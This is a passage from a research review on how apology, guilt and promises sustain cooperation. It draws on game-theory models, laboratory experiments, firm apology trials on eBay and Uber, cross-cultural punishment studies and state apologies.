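- **Below 1**, the cost of cooperating, players who made agreements, defected every round and apologised every time took over. The population cooperated less than it had under revenge alone.
- **Above 1**, honest apologisers took over and cooperation rose above the level that revenge had produced. They did best when the price was below the agreed compensation of 4.
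- **Above about 7**, in the version where players always continue to the end, revenge became the better strategy again.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call the lower limit a sincerity threshold and derive it exactly for the case without noise. The price of an apology must exceed 1 to protect an honest proposer from a cheat who also proposes, and about 1.19 to protect it from a cheat who only accepts. The second figure is higher because the honest player then pays the whole cost of arranging the deal.

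Apologies that carry only a small penalty are worse than none because forgiveness cancels the other penalties. A cheat who breaks the agreement without apologising loses 4 units of payoff and faces retaliation for the rest of the game. If the cheat can apologise for a loss of 0.5, it avoids both and can defect again in the next round.

The upper limit on the apology payment is harder to derive. In the simulation, it is lower than the roughly 13 that a player loses by slipping and not apologising (4 in compensation and about nine rounds of cooperation worth 1 each). This is probably in part because an apologiser can meet players who never apologise. If the apology payment is 7, the apologiser pays 7 for each of its own slips but receives only 4 for each of such a partner's.

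In a further version, each player had its own amount to offer when apologising and its own minimum to accept before forgiving. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. When errors were more frequent, the population settled more closely on particular values. Apology mattered less when the benefit of cooperating was only slightly greater than its cost.

Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* that designers should give software agents a way to apologise and forgive, because agents that take revenge after every breach would leave their users to sort out the quarrels. They also list what influences forgiveness: how serious the offence was, how often the offender has offended before, what the offender intended, whether the offender apologised and made repairs, and how kind the offender has been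 in the past. By their own account, their model covers only the apology and perhaps part of the offender's record.

The model's most important omission is intention. Players forgive a deliberate defection as readily as an accidental one, provided they receive the payment. The payment requirement keeps out cheats as a group, but unlike participants in the ten-society study, players don't judge whether a particular act was deliberate.

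### Guilt as a counter and a penalty

An apology repairs a wrong by giving payoff to somebody else. *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, models a wrongdoer who gives up payoff that nobody receives. It represents guilt using the count of offences, threshold and loss of payoff described in the first section. Each defection raises the count by 1. Once the count reaches the threshold, G, the agent can relieve its guilt by giving up an amount γ, which lowers the count by 1. Depending on its strategy, the agent then either switches to cooperation or keeps defecting.

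Pereira and colleagues concentrate on the two extreme guilt thresholds. An agent with an infinite threshold never feels guilty, while one with a threshold of zero feels guilty after its first defection. They report that the results also hold for thresholds in between.

The central strategy, here called the reformer, defects in the first round, feels guilty, which reduces its payoff by γ, and cooperates from then on. In the first version of the model, the reformer feels guilty regardless of how its partner behaves. Over ten rounds, with the payoffs from the first section, a reformer who meets a guiltless defector gets nothing in the first round, loses γ to guilt, and then loses 1 in each of the other nine rounds. It ends with −9 − γ, while the defector ends with 18. Defectors took over in every simulation of this version.

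In the second version, agents feel guilty only if the partner cooperated or also showed guilt. A reformer who meets a guiltless defector now feels no guilt and keeps defecting, so both end with zero. The table gives the row player's total over ten rounds.

| | Reformer | Guiltless defector | Guilty but unreformed defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reformer** | 9 − γ | 0 | −9 − γ |
| **Guiltless defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
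| **Guilty but unreformed defector** | 18 − 10γ | 0 | −10γ |

Reformers have an advantage over guiltless defectors as long as γ, the payoff an agent loses by punishing itself, is below 9, because two reformers then gain something from each other. Agents that feel guilty every round but never change are a greater threat. Their guilt is real, so reformers cooperate with them and lose payoff as a result. In a half-and-half mix, reformers do better than these agents only if γ exceeds 1, because repeated guilt then lowers the other agents' payoffs enough. Guilt can therefore spread when γ is between 1 and 9.

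Reformers are not especially nice partners, since they begin every relationship by defecting. This defection is deliberate because the model contains no accidents. Self-punishment also wastes payoff. With γ = 4, two reformers cooperate in nine rounds out of ten but end with 5 points each, half of what two unconditional cooperators would get. With γ close to 9, they cooperate just as often but score barely more than two defectors.

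The second version also requires agents to tell whether a partner feels guilty. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people can recognise guilt from signs such as frowning or avoiding eye contact. If an agent could fake these signs without losing γ points, it could defect every round against a reformer and keep all 18 points.

### Guilt that is hard to fake

People are not very good at spotting guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, cite evidence that guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no characteristic facial expression or posture, so their model varies how easy it is to fake. Their guilt-prone player cooperates, apologises if it defects by accident, and forgives partners who apologise. If a partner defects without a convincing apology, the guilt-prone player defects from then on. A faker defects and apologises every round, and each apology convinces the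 partner with probability p.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. In most of the simulations, a pair plays 20 rounds on average and makes accidental moves 1% of the time.

A rough calculation that ignores accidents shows how much a little detection helps. Two guilt-prone players earn 40 each over 20 rounds. A faker whom everybody believes earns 3 per round minus the cost of apologising, so apologies must cost more than 1, the same threshold as before, to keep its total below 40. If partners detect 5% of fake apologies, the faker earns 3 for about ten rounds before it is caught and 1 for about ten rounds afterwards. Its total is about 40.5 before subtracting the cost of apologies, so a cost of 0.05 per apology is enough to make faking unprofitable. If partners detect 10%,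 the faker earns only about 34 even when apologies cost nothing.

That covers whether a guilt-prone population can resist a few fakers, but not how easily one would arise. To estimate this, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations and measured what share of starting populations ended up guilt-prone instead of defecting. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt evolved most often at an apology cost of 0.4, out of the costs they tried. At 90%, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes worked less often, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve. In their model the apologiser loses the cost but the victim doesn't receive it, so high costs hurt honest players more than in the models with compensation.

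Guilt evolved most easily when fakers had to give up more than honest players to apologise, as they might if people demand bigger amends from someone who doesn't seem sorry. Longer relationships helped too. But a population of defectors is stable however much apologisers have to give up, so guilt-prone players need to be fairly common to begin with. The guilt-prone strategy also combines apologising with forgiving people who apologise, and Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they don't explain how the two came together.

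The model represents only the behaviour that guilt causes in people, so anything else that caused the same behaviour would fit the model equally well. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, accepts this and argues that modellers need psychological evidence about what guilt makes people do before they can use such a model to explain guilt. A machine could have the useful behaviour without the feeling, so its success would tell us little about whether it felt guilt.

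### Guilt among neighbours

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models the effort of monitoring a partner's feelings as a reduction in payoff, and has blind and responsive guilt compete in the same population.

When any agent could meet any other, the strategies beat one another in a cycle. Blind guilt beats responsive guilt because it avoids the payoff lost by watching. Guiltless defectors then exploit agents with blind guilt, and responsive guilt beats the defectors if watching doesn't reduce payoff too much. With ten rounds, a benefit of 2 from cooperation and self-punishment that reduces payoff by 1, the reduction from watching has to be less than about 0.73. Blind guilt never became established in these populations.

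Responsive guilt was most common when γ, the payoff an agent loses by punishing itself, was about 1, near the bottom of the range from 1 to 9. When γ exceeds 1, unconditional cooperators do better than reformers and displace them. The population can then lose its protection against defectors, who exploit the unconditional cooperators.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played with and copied only its four neighbours. With a benefit of 2 and a low cost of watching, responsive guilt now dominated for self-punishment costs between about 1 and 8. In a third arrangement, 1,000 agents formed a network with an average of four links each, but a few agents had far more links than the rest. With a benefit of 4, blind guilt became common in this network and cooperation was higher than on the grid. Agents who feel guilt tend to end up next to others like them, so even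 those with blind guilt seldom meet a defector.

The networks themselves explain part of this result, because clusters also protect unconditional cooperators. On the grid with a benefit of 4, these guiltless cooperators dominated for a wide range of costs. The study is good evidence that guilt needn't be responsive in a population with stable neighbourhoods, but weaker evidence that such a population needs guilt.

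### Whether a modelled apology is only a fine

In these models, an offender apologizes by paying γ, and play continues without any admission that the defection was wrong. The apology is much like a parking fine, which a driver can pay while thinking the rule is stupid and planning to park there again tomorrow. Renaming γ a "renewal fee" would not change any equation or result.

The philosopher Nick Smith expects more of an apology. In passages from his book *I Was Wrong*, quoted in *Guilt for Non-Humans* by Pereira, Han and colleagues, the offender recognises the act as a wrong and shares a commitment to the value it violated. For Smith, guilt is fitting because it accompanies that recognition, and it pushes the offender towards reform and redress. The modelled apologies include redress but not reform. The honest apologiser has nothing to reform, since it meant to cooperate all along, and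 the cheat who apologises every round does not intend to reform. The guilt model does include reform, but its agents regard defection as wrong only because the modellers defined it that way.

The modellers reply that giving up payoff to apologise serves the same function as sincerity. Pereira and colleagues appeal to the handicap principle from biology, which holds that a signal is reliable if sending it requires a large sacrifice. A player who plans to cooperate for years gains a lot from being forgiven, while a player who plans to defect tomorrow gains only one more round. If the sacrifice is above the threshold, only the first player has reason to make it, so making it is evidence of good intentions. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues report that most apologies in their model do come from players who meant to cooperate.

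This is a good reply as far as prediction goes, because a victim deciding whether to continue can learn something from a costly apology that they couldn't learn from a paid parking ticket. However, the inference requires the payment to be about equally burdensome for everyone. One point is worth the same to every player in these models, but in real life a rich cheat may hardly notice a payment that would ruin an honest neighbour. The reply also gives the words of an apology no role of their own. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines that role with language models.

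Admitting fault also serves no purpose in these models because both players already know who defected and that defecting breaks the agreement. In real disputes, people often disagree about these things. Suppose a man eats food from a shared fridge, believing that everything in it is common property, and his flatmate thinks he stole it. If he pays for the food but says nothing, he may do the same next week, and she may again think it is theft. They would both know which rule applies from now on if he said that he should have asked.

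Admitting a wrong can therefore affect future cooperation in a way that payment doesn't, even for a functionalist who cares only about effects. Modellers could test this by giving players different ideas of what counts as defection and letting an apology state which rule the apologiser accepts. If such apologies restored cooperation with a smaller payment than was needed without a statement, payment would be only part of what makes an apology sincere.

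## Experiments on promises, intentions and apologies between people

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce, even though a promise without a penalty is worthless in the commitment models. An experimenter can find out how much the promise itself affects behavior by controlling who gets the chance to make one.

### Promises without a penalty

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had 230 pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a single round of a trust game. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go into partnership with B, who then chose whether to make an effort. If B made no effort, B earned $14 and A earned nothing. If B made the effort, B earned $10 and A had a five-in-six chance of earning $12 and otherwise earned nothing. So when A ended up with nothing after entering a partnership, A couldn't tell whether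 B had been selfish or unlucky.

In some sessions, B could first write A a non-binding note in B's own words. In others, A wrote the note, or staying out paid $7 instead of $5.

| | No notes | Note from B | Note from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying out pays $5** | | | |
| A joins | 56% | 74% | 67% |
| B makes the effort | 44% | 67% | 39% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| **Staying out pays $7** | | | |
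| A joins | 23% | 47% | – |
| B makes the effort | 25% | 49% | – |
| Both | 8% | 31% | – |

Notes from B, the player who could let the other down, more than doubled the share of successful partnerships. Notes from A made no significant difference, so contact between the two players isn't enough by itself.

Of the 48 Bs whose notes contained a promise, 79% made the effort, compared with 33% of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. Bs chose whether to promise, so part of this gap could arise because honest people promise more readily. But the experimenters decided which sessions had notes, and across both payoff versions the notes raised the share of Bs who made the effort from 34% to 57%. If promises had only revealed which Bs were honest, the overall share would not have risen.

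Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion, a reluctance to give people less than they expect. Let q be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B making the effort. B then thinks A expects 10q dollars, and A gets nothing if B is selfish. If k measures how sensitive B is to guilt, selfishness is worth 14 − 10kq to B and effort is worth 10, so B makes the effort when kq is above 0.4. Someone with a k of 0.6 will do it if they think A puts the probability above two thirds. A promise raises A's expectations, so B would feel guiltier about breaking it. This guilt discourages B from breaking the promise, as compensation does in the commitment models, but nobody has to collect it.

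The players' estimates fit this account. In the $5 sessions with notes from B, Bs who made the effort thought, on average, that As had put the probability of effort at 73%, while selfish Bs thought 45%. But the experimenters asked for these estimates after the choice, and a person who has just made an effort may assume that everybody expected it.

A simpler possibility is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations and found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, let players send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as if no messages had been possible. If people disliked breaking their word, a ready-made promise should have worked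 as well as a handwritten one. Charness and Dufwenberg interpret their results as mostly favouring guilt aversion, with some support for a dislike of lying. Neither motive alone seems to explain both experiments.

Players might also keep promises because the experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeats the original experiment under a double-blind procedure meant to remove that pressure, and reports statistically indistinguishable results. The effect therefore seems robust when keeping a promise means giving up $4.

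### Seeing what a partner meant to do

In a noisy repeated game, knowing what the other player just tried to do is as important as knowing what they promise to do. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied repeated games in which errors sometimes changed a player's chosen move. In one version players saw both the outcome and the move their partner had intended, and in the control version they saw only the outcome.

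Visible intentions raised cooperation to about its level in games without errors. Most players responded to the intention, not the outcome. They also used simpler strategies that needed less memory, as one would expect. A player who can see the intention needs only the last round, while the intention recogniser in the models needs a record of several rounds to average out accidents.

Outcomes still mattered to a minority of players, even though they knew what their partners had intended. When cooperation paid well, some forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident. When it paid poorly, some punished defections they knew were accidental.

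People outside a laboratory cannot see intentions directly, so the experiment measures how useful intention recognition would be if it never failed. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested a more realistic version in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, where players could only tell each other which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, though most participants lied at least occasionally.

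The effect of messages depended on the payoffs. Arechar and colleagues report that a player who cooperated lost 2 points in both versions of the game, while the partner gained 4 points in the first version and 3 in the second. Messages increased cooperation in the first version and reduced it in the second. Leaving errors aside, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner earns more than constant defection if the chance of another round exceeds one half in the first version and two thirds in the second, so players have less reason to want the relationship to last in the second. Arechar and colleagues conclude that cheap talk promotes cooperation in repeated games only where self-interest already favours it.

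The trust game appears to contradict this, because B had no selfish reason to make the effort and notes still helped. One difference is that Arechar's players only indicated a move, which resembles the ready-made promise that had little effect in *Broken Promises*. If this difference explains the results, a declared intention has little effect by itself and depends largely on what people write around it. None of these experiments varied the wording and the payoffs together, so this explanation is a guess.

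### Apologies after ambiguous and deliberate wrongs

To study apologies, an experimenter needs participants to wrong each other in a way that might have been an accident. Fischbacher and Utikal (2010), in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, used a quiz. The first player answered a multiple-choice question. If the answer was correct, that player lost 40 points and the partner gained 120. The partner then faced a question with the same stakes. The questions were easy (one asked for the capital of Japan), and about 85% of players could answer them. A partner who answered wrong after receiving 120 points might not have known the answer, or might have been pretending.

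The partner could then write a message, and the first player could pay a fifth of a point for each point deducted from the partner. Sending a message cost 5 points in some sessions and was not allowed in others. Some sessions had no quiz, and players chose whether to give up the 40 points, so every refusal was deliberate. Everyone played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The working paper reports 356 participants, although its five groups add up to 304.

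The table shows how often victims punished. Fischbacher and Utikal counted a message as an apology only if it both accepted blame and expressed regret.

| | After an apology | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible accident, free message | 48% | 65% |
| Possible accident, message costs 5 points | 58% | 79% |
| Clearly deliberate | 71% | 57% |

When nobody could send a message, victims punished possible accidents 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 48% after a free apology. Staying silent when an apology was possible therefore raised the risk of punishment more than apologising lowered it, because victims expected an apology and resented its absence. An apology either prevented punishment or did little to reduce it, since victims who punished despite one deducted about as many points as they took from people who hadn't apologised.

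The finding that apologies for deliberate wrongs backfire is the most quoted result and the least secure. There were only 44 deliberate offences, and the percentages imply that about seven of the offenders apologised, so 71% means roughly five people. In the working paper's regression, the difference in how often victims punished is not significant. Fischbacher and Utikal (2013) kept the claim in the published article and cite two other studies that support it. In an ultimatum game experiment, where a low offer is always deliberate, people rejected low offers more often after an apology than after no message. In a study of children, fifth graders accepted an apology only if they believed the harm was unintentional, while intention made no difference to second graders. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

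Offenders mostly apologised to protect themselves. When victims could punish, 41% of offences led to an apology, compared with 9% when they couldn't. Fischbacher and Utikal calculate that the second player could earn most by failing the question on purpose and apologising, which matches the strategy in the evolutionary models of defecting and apologising every time. The strategy is profitable because the apology costs far less than the sincerity threshold. Failing the question saves 40 points, so an apology would have to cost more than 40 to deter cheats, and here it cost nothing or 5. The threshold can explain why victims found the 5-point apologies no more convincing than the free ones, but not why they took notice of either.

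Utikal (2013) compared honest and fake apologies in another laboratory experiment and found that some people find even an honest apology hard to make, and a fake one harder. Fake apologies were rarer and worded differently, and victims forgave honest apologisers more often. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, guilt evolves most easily when fakers have to give up more than honest players. Utikal's results are some evidence that they do, even when apologising involves no payment.

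### What a sacrifice adds

In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) derived the same lower and upper limits on the cost of a sincere apology as in the other models. They then ran three experiments with Japanese students to see whether victims notice the cost.

In the first experiment, 60 students imagined a friend who forgot to return an electronic dictionary. They judged the friend's apology 0.88 standard deviations more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch. A free lunch might put people in a good mood, so in the second experiment the offender's sacrifice did not benefit the victim. The 77 students judged an offender who cancelled a flight or a shift at work to apologise 1.04 standard deviations more sincere than one who apologised at the next chance meeting.

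The third experiment used real money and an invented partner, who kept 800 of 1,000 yen. All 42 students then received the same handwritten note, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it, and half believed that sending it was free. Students found the paid note more sincere, by 1.11 standard deviations. When they were allowed to send a complaint back, 7 of 21 did so after the free note and 1 of 21 after the paid one. The fee was above the threshold in this experiment, at least if the partner's gain is measured against an equal split, which makes it 300 yen.

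In a follow-up, readers rated an apology 4.67 out of 5 for sincerity when the offender had waited an hour outside the victim's workplace to make it. The rating was 3.41 when a train accident had instead left the offender stranded for an hour, lower than the 3.83 for an apology without any inconvenience. Inconvenience made an apology seem more sincere only when the offender chose it for the victim's sake. This supports the signalling models over the idea that victims just want the offender to suffer in return.

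The samples are small, though, and the main outcome is a rating of sincerity, not forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Watanabe themselves expect a low-cost apology to be enough when forgiving brings a large benefit and risks little. They mention three experiments with repeated games, in which players' earnings depended on whether they trusted the offender again, with differing results. One found that free apologies did little, one that they helped somewhat and costly ones helped more, and one that they helped and the level of cost made no significant difference. Ohtsubo and Higuchi later tried and failed to replicate an earlier finding that, after an accident, a costly apology seems more sincere than a free one but does no more to win forgiveness.

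### Apologies from firms

*The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with customers of a company that sold goods on the German eBay site. Between November 2007 and April 2008, 632 customers left a neutral or negative rating, and each received one of three emails asking them to withdraw it. One email contained an apology, another offered €2.50 and the third offered €5. The average purchase had cost €23.20.

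Of the customers who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 22.9% of those offered €5 and 19.3% of those offered €2.50. Among customers offered money, each extra €10 on the purchase price lowered the chance of withdrawal by about 5 percentage points. The price made no significant difference among those who received the apology.

That is a big gap, but the emails differed in more than the apology. The apologetic one also explained what had gone wrong (a manufacturer had sent the wrong goods, for instance) and expressed hope that "we could resolve this problem together". The other two expressed no regret and asked for bank details, so they read a bit like bribes. Every customer received an email with a request, so the trial can't show how many would have withdrawn their rating without one.

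The largest trial, reported in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), studied 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets whose trips had taken much longer than the app predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, riders received one of three apologies or none, and a $5 coupon or none, so one group received nothing. The researchers publicly registered their plan, *Apologizing on Demand* (2017), the day before the trial started. Three of them worked for Uber at the time.

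The table shows the estimated change in later spending compared with riders who received nothing, after subtracting the value of any coupons used. The margin of error is about one percentage point, and slightly more for apologies with a promise.

| | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology admitting that the estimate was wrong | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Apology with a promise to improve | −0.2% | −1.4% |
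| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Apologies without a coupon made no clear difference in the first week, and Halperin and colleagues report that the pooled effect of the three apologies had become significantly negative by day 84. They conclude that the best apology includes a coupon. But riders who received only the coupon spent about as much as those who also received a basic apology, so the benefit may come from the coupon rather than the apology. In favour of their conclusion, a $5 coupon sent straight after a bad ride did more than one sent at a random time, which suggests that riders saw it as making amends.

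All of these effects are small compared with the damage done by the delay. The researchers estimate that a badly delayed rider later spends 5% to 10% less than a similar rider who arrived on time.

### Why words beat money on eBay but not on Uber

The eBay and Uber results differ partly because the trials made different comparisons. In the eBay trial, the money was payment for a favour and came without any expression of regret. In the Uber trial, riders received a coupon as a gift, either with or without an apology. The eBay result shows that an apology with an explanation works better than a cash offer of that kind, but an apology could still add nothing to an unconditional coupon.

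The researchers also measured different outcomes. Withdrawing a rating takes a minute and exposes the customer to no further risk, whereas taking another Uber means relying on the same estimates again. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's reasoning predicts that a verbal apology alone will work better when the victim loses little by forgiving, as on eBay. Fischbacher and Utikal's experiment also fits this prediction, since victims never met the same partner again and saved money by not punishing. A customer may sincerely accept an apology and still take the bus instead of an Uber. To test this properly, a firm would have to track ratings and purchases for the same customers.

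The stakes explain less of the difference between the eBay and Uber results. The larger cash offer on eBay was worth about a fifth of an average purchase, and the Uber coupon about a ninth of what a rider in the trial spent in a week. By these rough measures the coupon was no more generous, yet it worked better. The cash offers on eBay were less effective at higher prices, but that doesn't explain why verbal apologies failed on Uber.

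Differences in severity don't explain the conflicting results either. Halperin and colleagues found that their messages worked less well after moderate delays than after slight or extreme ones. They had predicted this, reasoning that a slight delay is compatible with good service and people can blame an extreme one on weather or traffic, while a moderate one looks like the company's fault. The pattern was clearest for the apology with a coupon, but there were signs of it for the coupon alone, so it may have little to do with apologising. Another possibility is that some riders only learned from the email that they had been ten minutes late, whereas customers who have just left a bad review already know that something went wrong.

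Repeating an apology can change its effect, but repetition can't explain the difference, because an apology in words alone did little on Uber even the first time. Halperin and colleagues sent a second apology to half of a subsample of riders who had another late trip, and a third to half of those who then had yet another. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2% in the short term. The second made no significant difference, and the third reduced spending. Their published article (Halperin et al., 2022) repeats the warning that an apology can be worse than nothing, particularly when it isn't the first.

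Their explanation is that an apology implies a promise to do better, which the next late trip breaks. This would also explain why the email with an explicit promise did worst. Their VoxEU article *Why do we apologise?* summarises earlier laboratory work in which apologies worked best as promises, but Uber, unlike a player in a laboratory, can't simply decide to keep its promise, because it doesn't control traffic. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that a third apology without a coupon had no significant effect, although it implied the same promise.

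In the models of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, a victim who receives a large enough payment forgives the tenth offence as readily as the first. Uber's riders became less forgiving after repeated offences, even when the apology came with $5. If forgiveness declined in the same way in the models, apology would lose most of its value for honest players who make frequent mistakes, the players it was supposed to help.

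## Evidence on group cohesion

The Uber trial comes closest of these experiments to testing whether people stay after an apology, because riders could stop using the service and the trial recorded how much they spent afterwards. However, riders don't belong to a group. Most of the other experiments on promises, intentions and apologies brought strangers together for a few rounds, so participants had no group to identify with or leave. These experiments measured cooperation, punishment or perceived sincerity, but not cohesion.

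### How to measure cohesion

Researchers can count how many members stay once they are free to leave. Staying is weaker evidence of cohesion when leaving is difficult. Identification and trust are harder to observe, so researchers usually ask members about them or let members lend each other money with no guarantee of repayment. These measures can give different results, since a soldier may be proud of his regiment but distrust its commanders.

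A group's cooperation rate can be a poor measure of its cohesion. In the public goods game from the first section, four members have 10 coins each. If the members are a road crew whose overseer fines anyone who keeps a coin, all four contribute everything and the cooperation rate is 100%. But when the overseer falls ill, contributions stop and two of the workers look for another job. The members could instead be four old friends who share a boat. They have each other's house keys and have turned down places on better boats, but each contributes only 2 coins to repairs, a rate of 20%. A researcher could tell the two groups apart by suspending the fines for a round and offering every member a place in another group.

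### Punishment in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each member had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid all four members 0.4 tokens each. In one version, members could also punish each other anonymously after seeing the contributions. Each punishment point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

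The table gives average contributions in eight of the cities, and the last column is calculated from them. A contributed token takes 1 from its owner and pays out 1.6 in total, so a rise of one token in the average contribution raises average earnings by 0.6.

| | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Change in earnings before subtracting the cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
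| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +5.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +3.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +5.5 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +4.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +1.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. People punished free-riders to a similar extent almost everywhere, but the cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, while in Muscat and Athens people punished high contributors about as harshly as low ones. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its groups contributed (rank correlation −0.90).

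Revenge explains some antisocial punishment. Players who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish contributors in the next round, presumably because they suspected contributors of having punished them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

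The correlation doesn't prove that antisocial punishment lowers contributions. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* makes this point about such comparisons between societies, and reports an experiment in which a higher level of cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. If that effect were the main one, Boston should have had more antisocial punishment than Athens. But the cities that later punished contributors most were already contributing less in the first round with punishment, before anybody had experienced it. When Herrmann and colleagues allowed for each group's first-round contributions, an extra point of antisocial punishment was still associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 when they also allowed for differences between cities. Antisocial punishment therefore probably causes some of the reduction in contributions.

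The effect of punishment on cooperation depends on the task as well as the culture. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran two games in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the standard game, antisocial punishment harmed cooperation, as in Athens. In the second game, the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received. Participants punished less in that game, and the option to punish raised contributions substantially.

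Even where punishment works, it supports whatever rule the group has. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* cites sexual purity norms as an example of rules that people punish others for breaking without any benefit to the group. High compliance with such a rule could reflect loyalty to the group or fear of its other members.

All of these experiments measured contributions. Herrmann and colleagues show that the same practice can help one group cooperate and fail to help another. The groups in their 16 cities were fixed and anonymous, so a high contributor in Athens who lost tokens every round could not leave. The experiment did not test whether the Athenian groups would break up sooner if members could leave, though it would be natural to expect this.

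### Choosing a group, expelling members and judging insiders

When people can choose between institutions, we can observe which one they prefer as well as how much they contribute. Based on the table, a self-interested student in Boston should prefer the game with punishment if members each assign fewer than about 1.3 points per round, since each point removes 4 tokens in total. In Athens, any punishment leaves the average member worse off than in the game without it.

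Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), let participants in Germany choose repeatedly between a group with punishment and one without. Most chose the group without punishment at first, but by the end nearly everybody had moved to the other group, where contributions were high. The experiment measured whether people stayed in a group, but they may have stayed for the money and felt no attachment to the other members. The results from Athens and Riyadh suggest that the same choice might turn out differently elsewhere.

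Expelling free-riders can raise a group's average level of cooperation while reducing its cohesion. Suppose three members of one of these groups each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, so the average contribution is 15. If the three expel the fourth, the average rises to 20, although nobody contributes more and the group has lost a quarter of its members.

The three who remain don't necessarily gain either. If each token still pays 0.4 to every remaining member, they earn 24 each, as before. They earn 32 each only if they can divide the expelled member's share among themselves, and whether they can depends on the good, as in the models of exclusion. A study of expulsion would therefore need to follow the same individuals before and after the vote, and ask those who remain whether they feel safer or fear being expelled next.

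Groups may also judge a wrong differently depending on who committed it. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, describe an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a member of their own language group. Participants punished offenders from another language group significantly more than offenders from their own. This leniency toward members might keep offenders in the group, but it might also drive their victims out. The experiment did not measure whether anyone wanted to leave.

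### Apologies by states

A state that has killed or dispossessed some of its own citizens has a problem of cohesion, and governments increasingly respond by apologizing. *Examining the 'age of apology'* (Zoodsma and Schaafsma, 2022) presents a database of 329 political apologies for human rights violations by 74 countries. Most were for violations connected with a war or civil war, and on average they came more than a generation afterwards. Established liberal democracies and countries in transition to democracy offered most of the apologies. *Vizualizing Apologies for Human Rights Violations*, an undated chart based on the database, gives a later total of 376, including 60 by Japan.

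In *Apology Diplomacy*, Mattes and Weeks (2025) count 69 apologies to citizens of other countries from 1947 to 1999, about 1.3 a year, and 137 from 2000 to 2022, about 6 a year. Sagherian-Dickey, Schaafsma and colleagues (2022) report in *Meaningless gestures or pathway to healing and reconciliation* that nearly half of the apologies in their database were addressed to a group within the apologising country.

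In *These Are Not Just Words*, Zoodsma, Schaafsma and colleagues analysed the texts of 203 apologies from 50 countries. They looked for much the same parts that linguists find in apologies between individuals, as well as praise of the victims and "re-inclusion", a statement that the victims belong to the community. Re-inclusion bears most directly on cohesion, because a massacre followed by decades of denial implies that some citizens don't count.

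Most of the apologies contain only some of these elements. Most express regret, acknowledge wrongdoing and recognise suffering, all of which a government can do without paying anyone.

It is also harder for a state than for a person to keep a promise, because its next government may not share the regret. QOSHE's *How not to say you’re sorry* (2026) describes the apology that the parliament of Victoria, Australia, made to First Peoples in December 2025. The apology passed by 56 votes to 27. The opposition voted against it and has pledged to repeal the related treaty legislation within 100 days if it wins the November 2026 state election.

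### Whether victims forgive

In *Belief in the Malleability of Groups Strengthens the Tenuous Link*, Wohl, Cohen-Chen and colleagues describe the evidence for a strong link between collective apologies and forgiveness as elusive. They proposed that a collective apology leads to forgiveness only among people who believe that groups can change. They measured that belief in one study and manipulated it in another, and it affected the link between apology and forgiveness in both. This makes sense if a collective apology works as a promise to change, since people have little reason to trust that promise from a group they think can't change.

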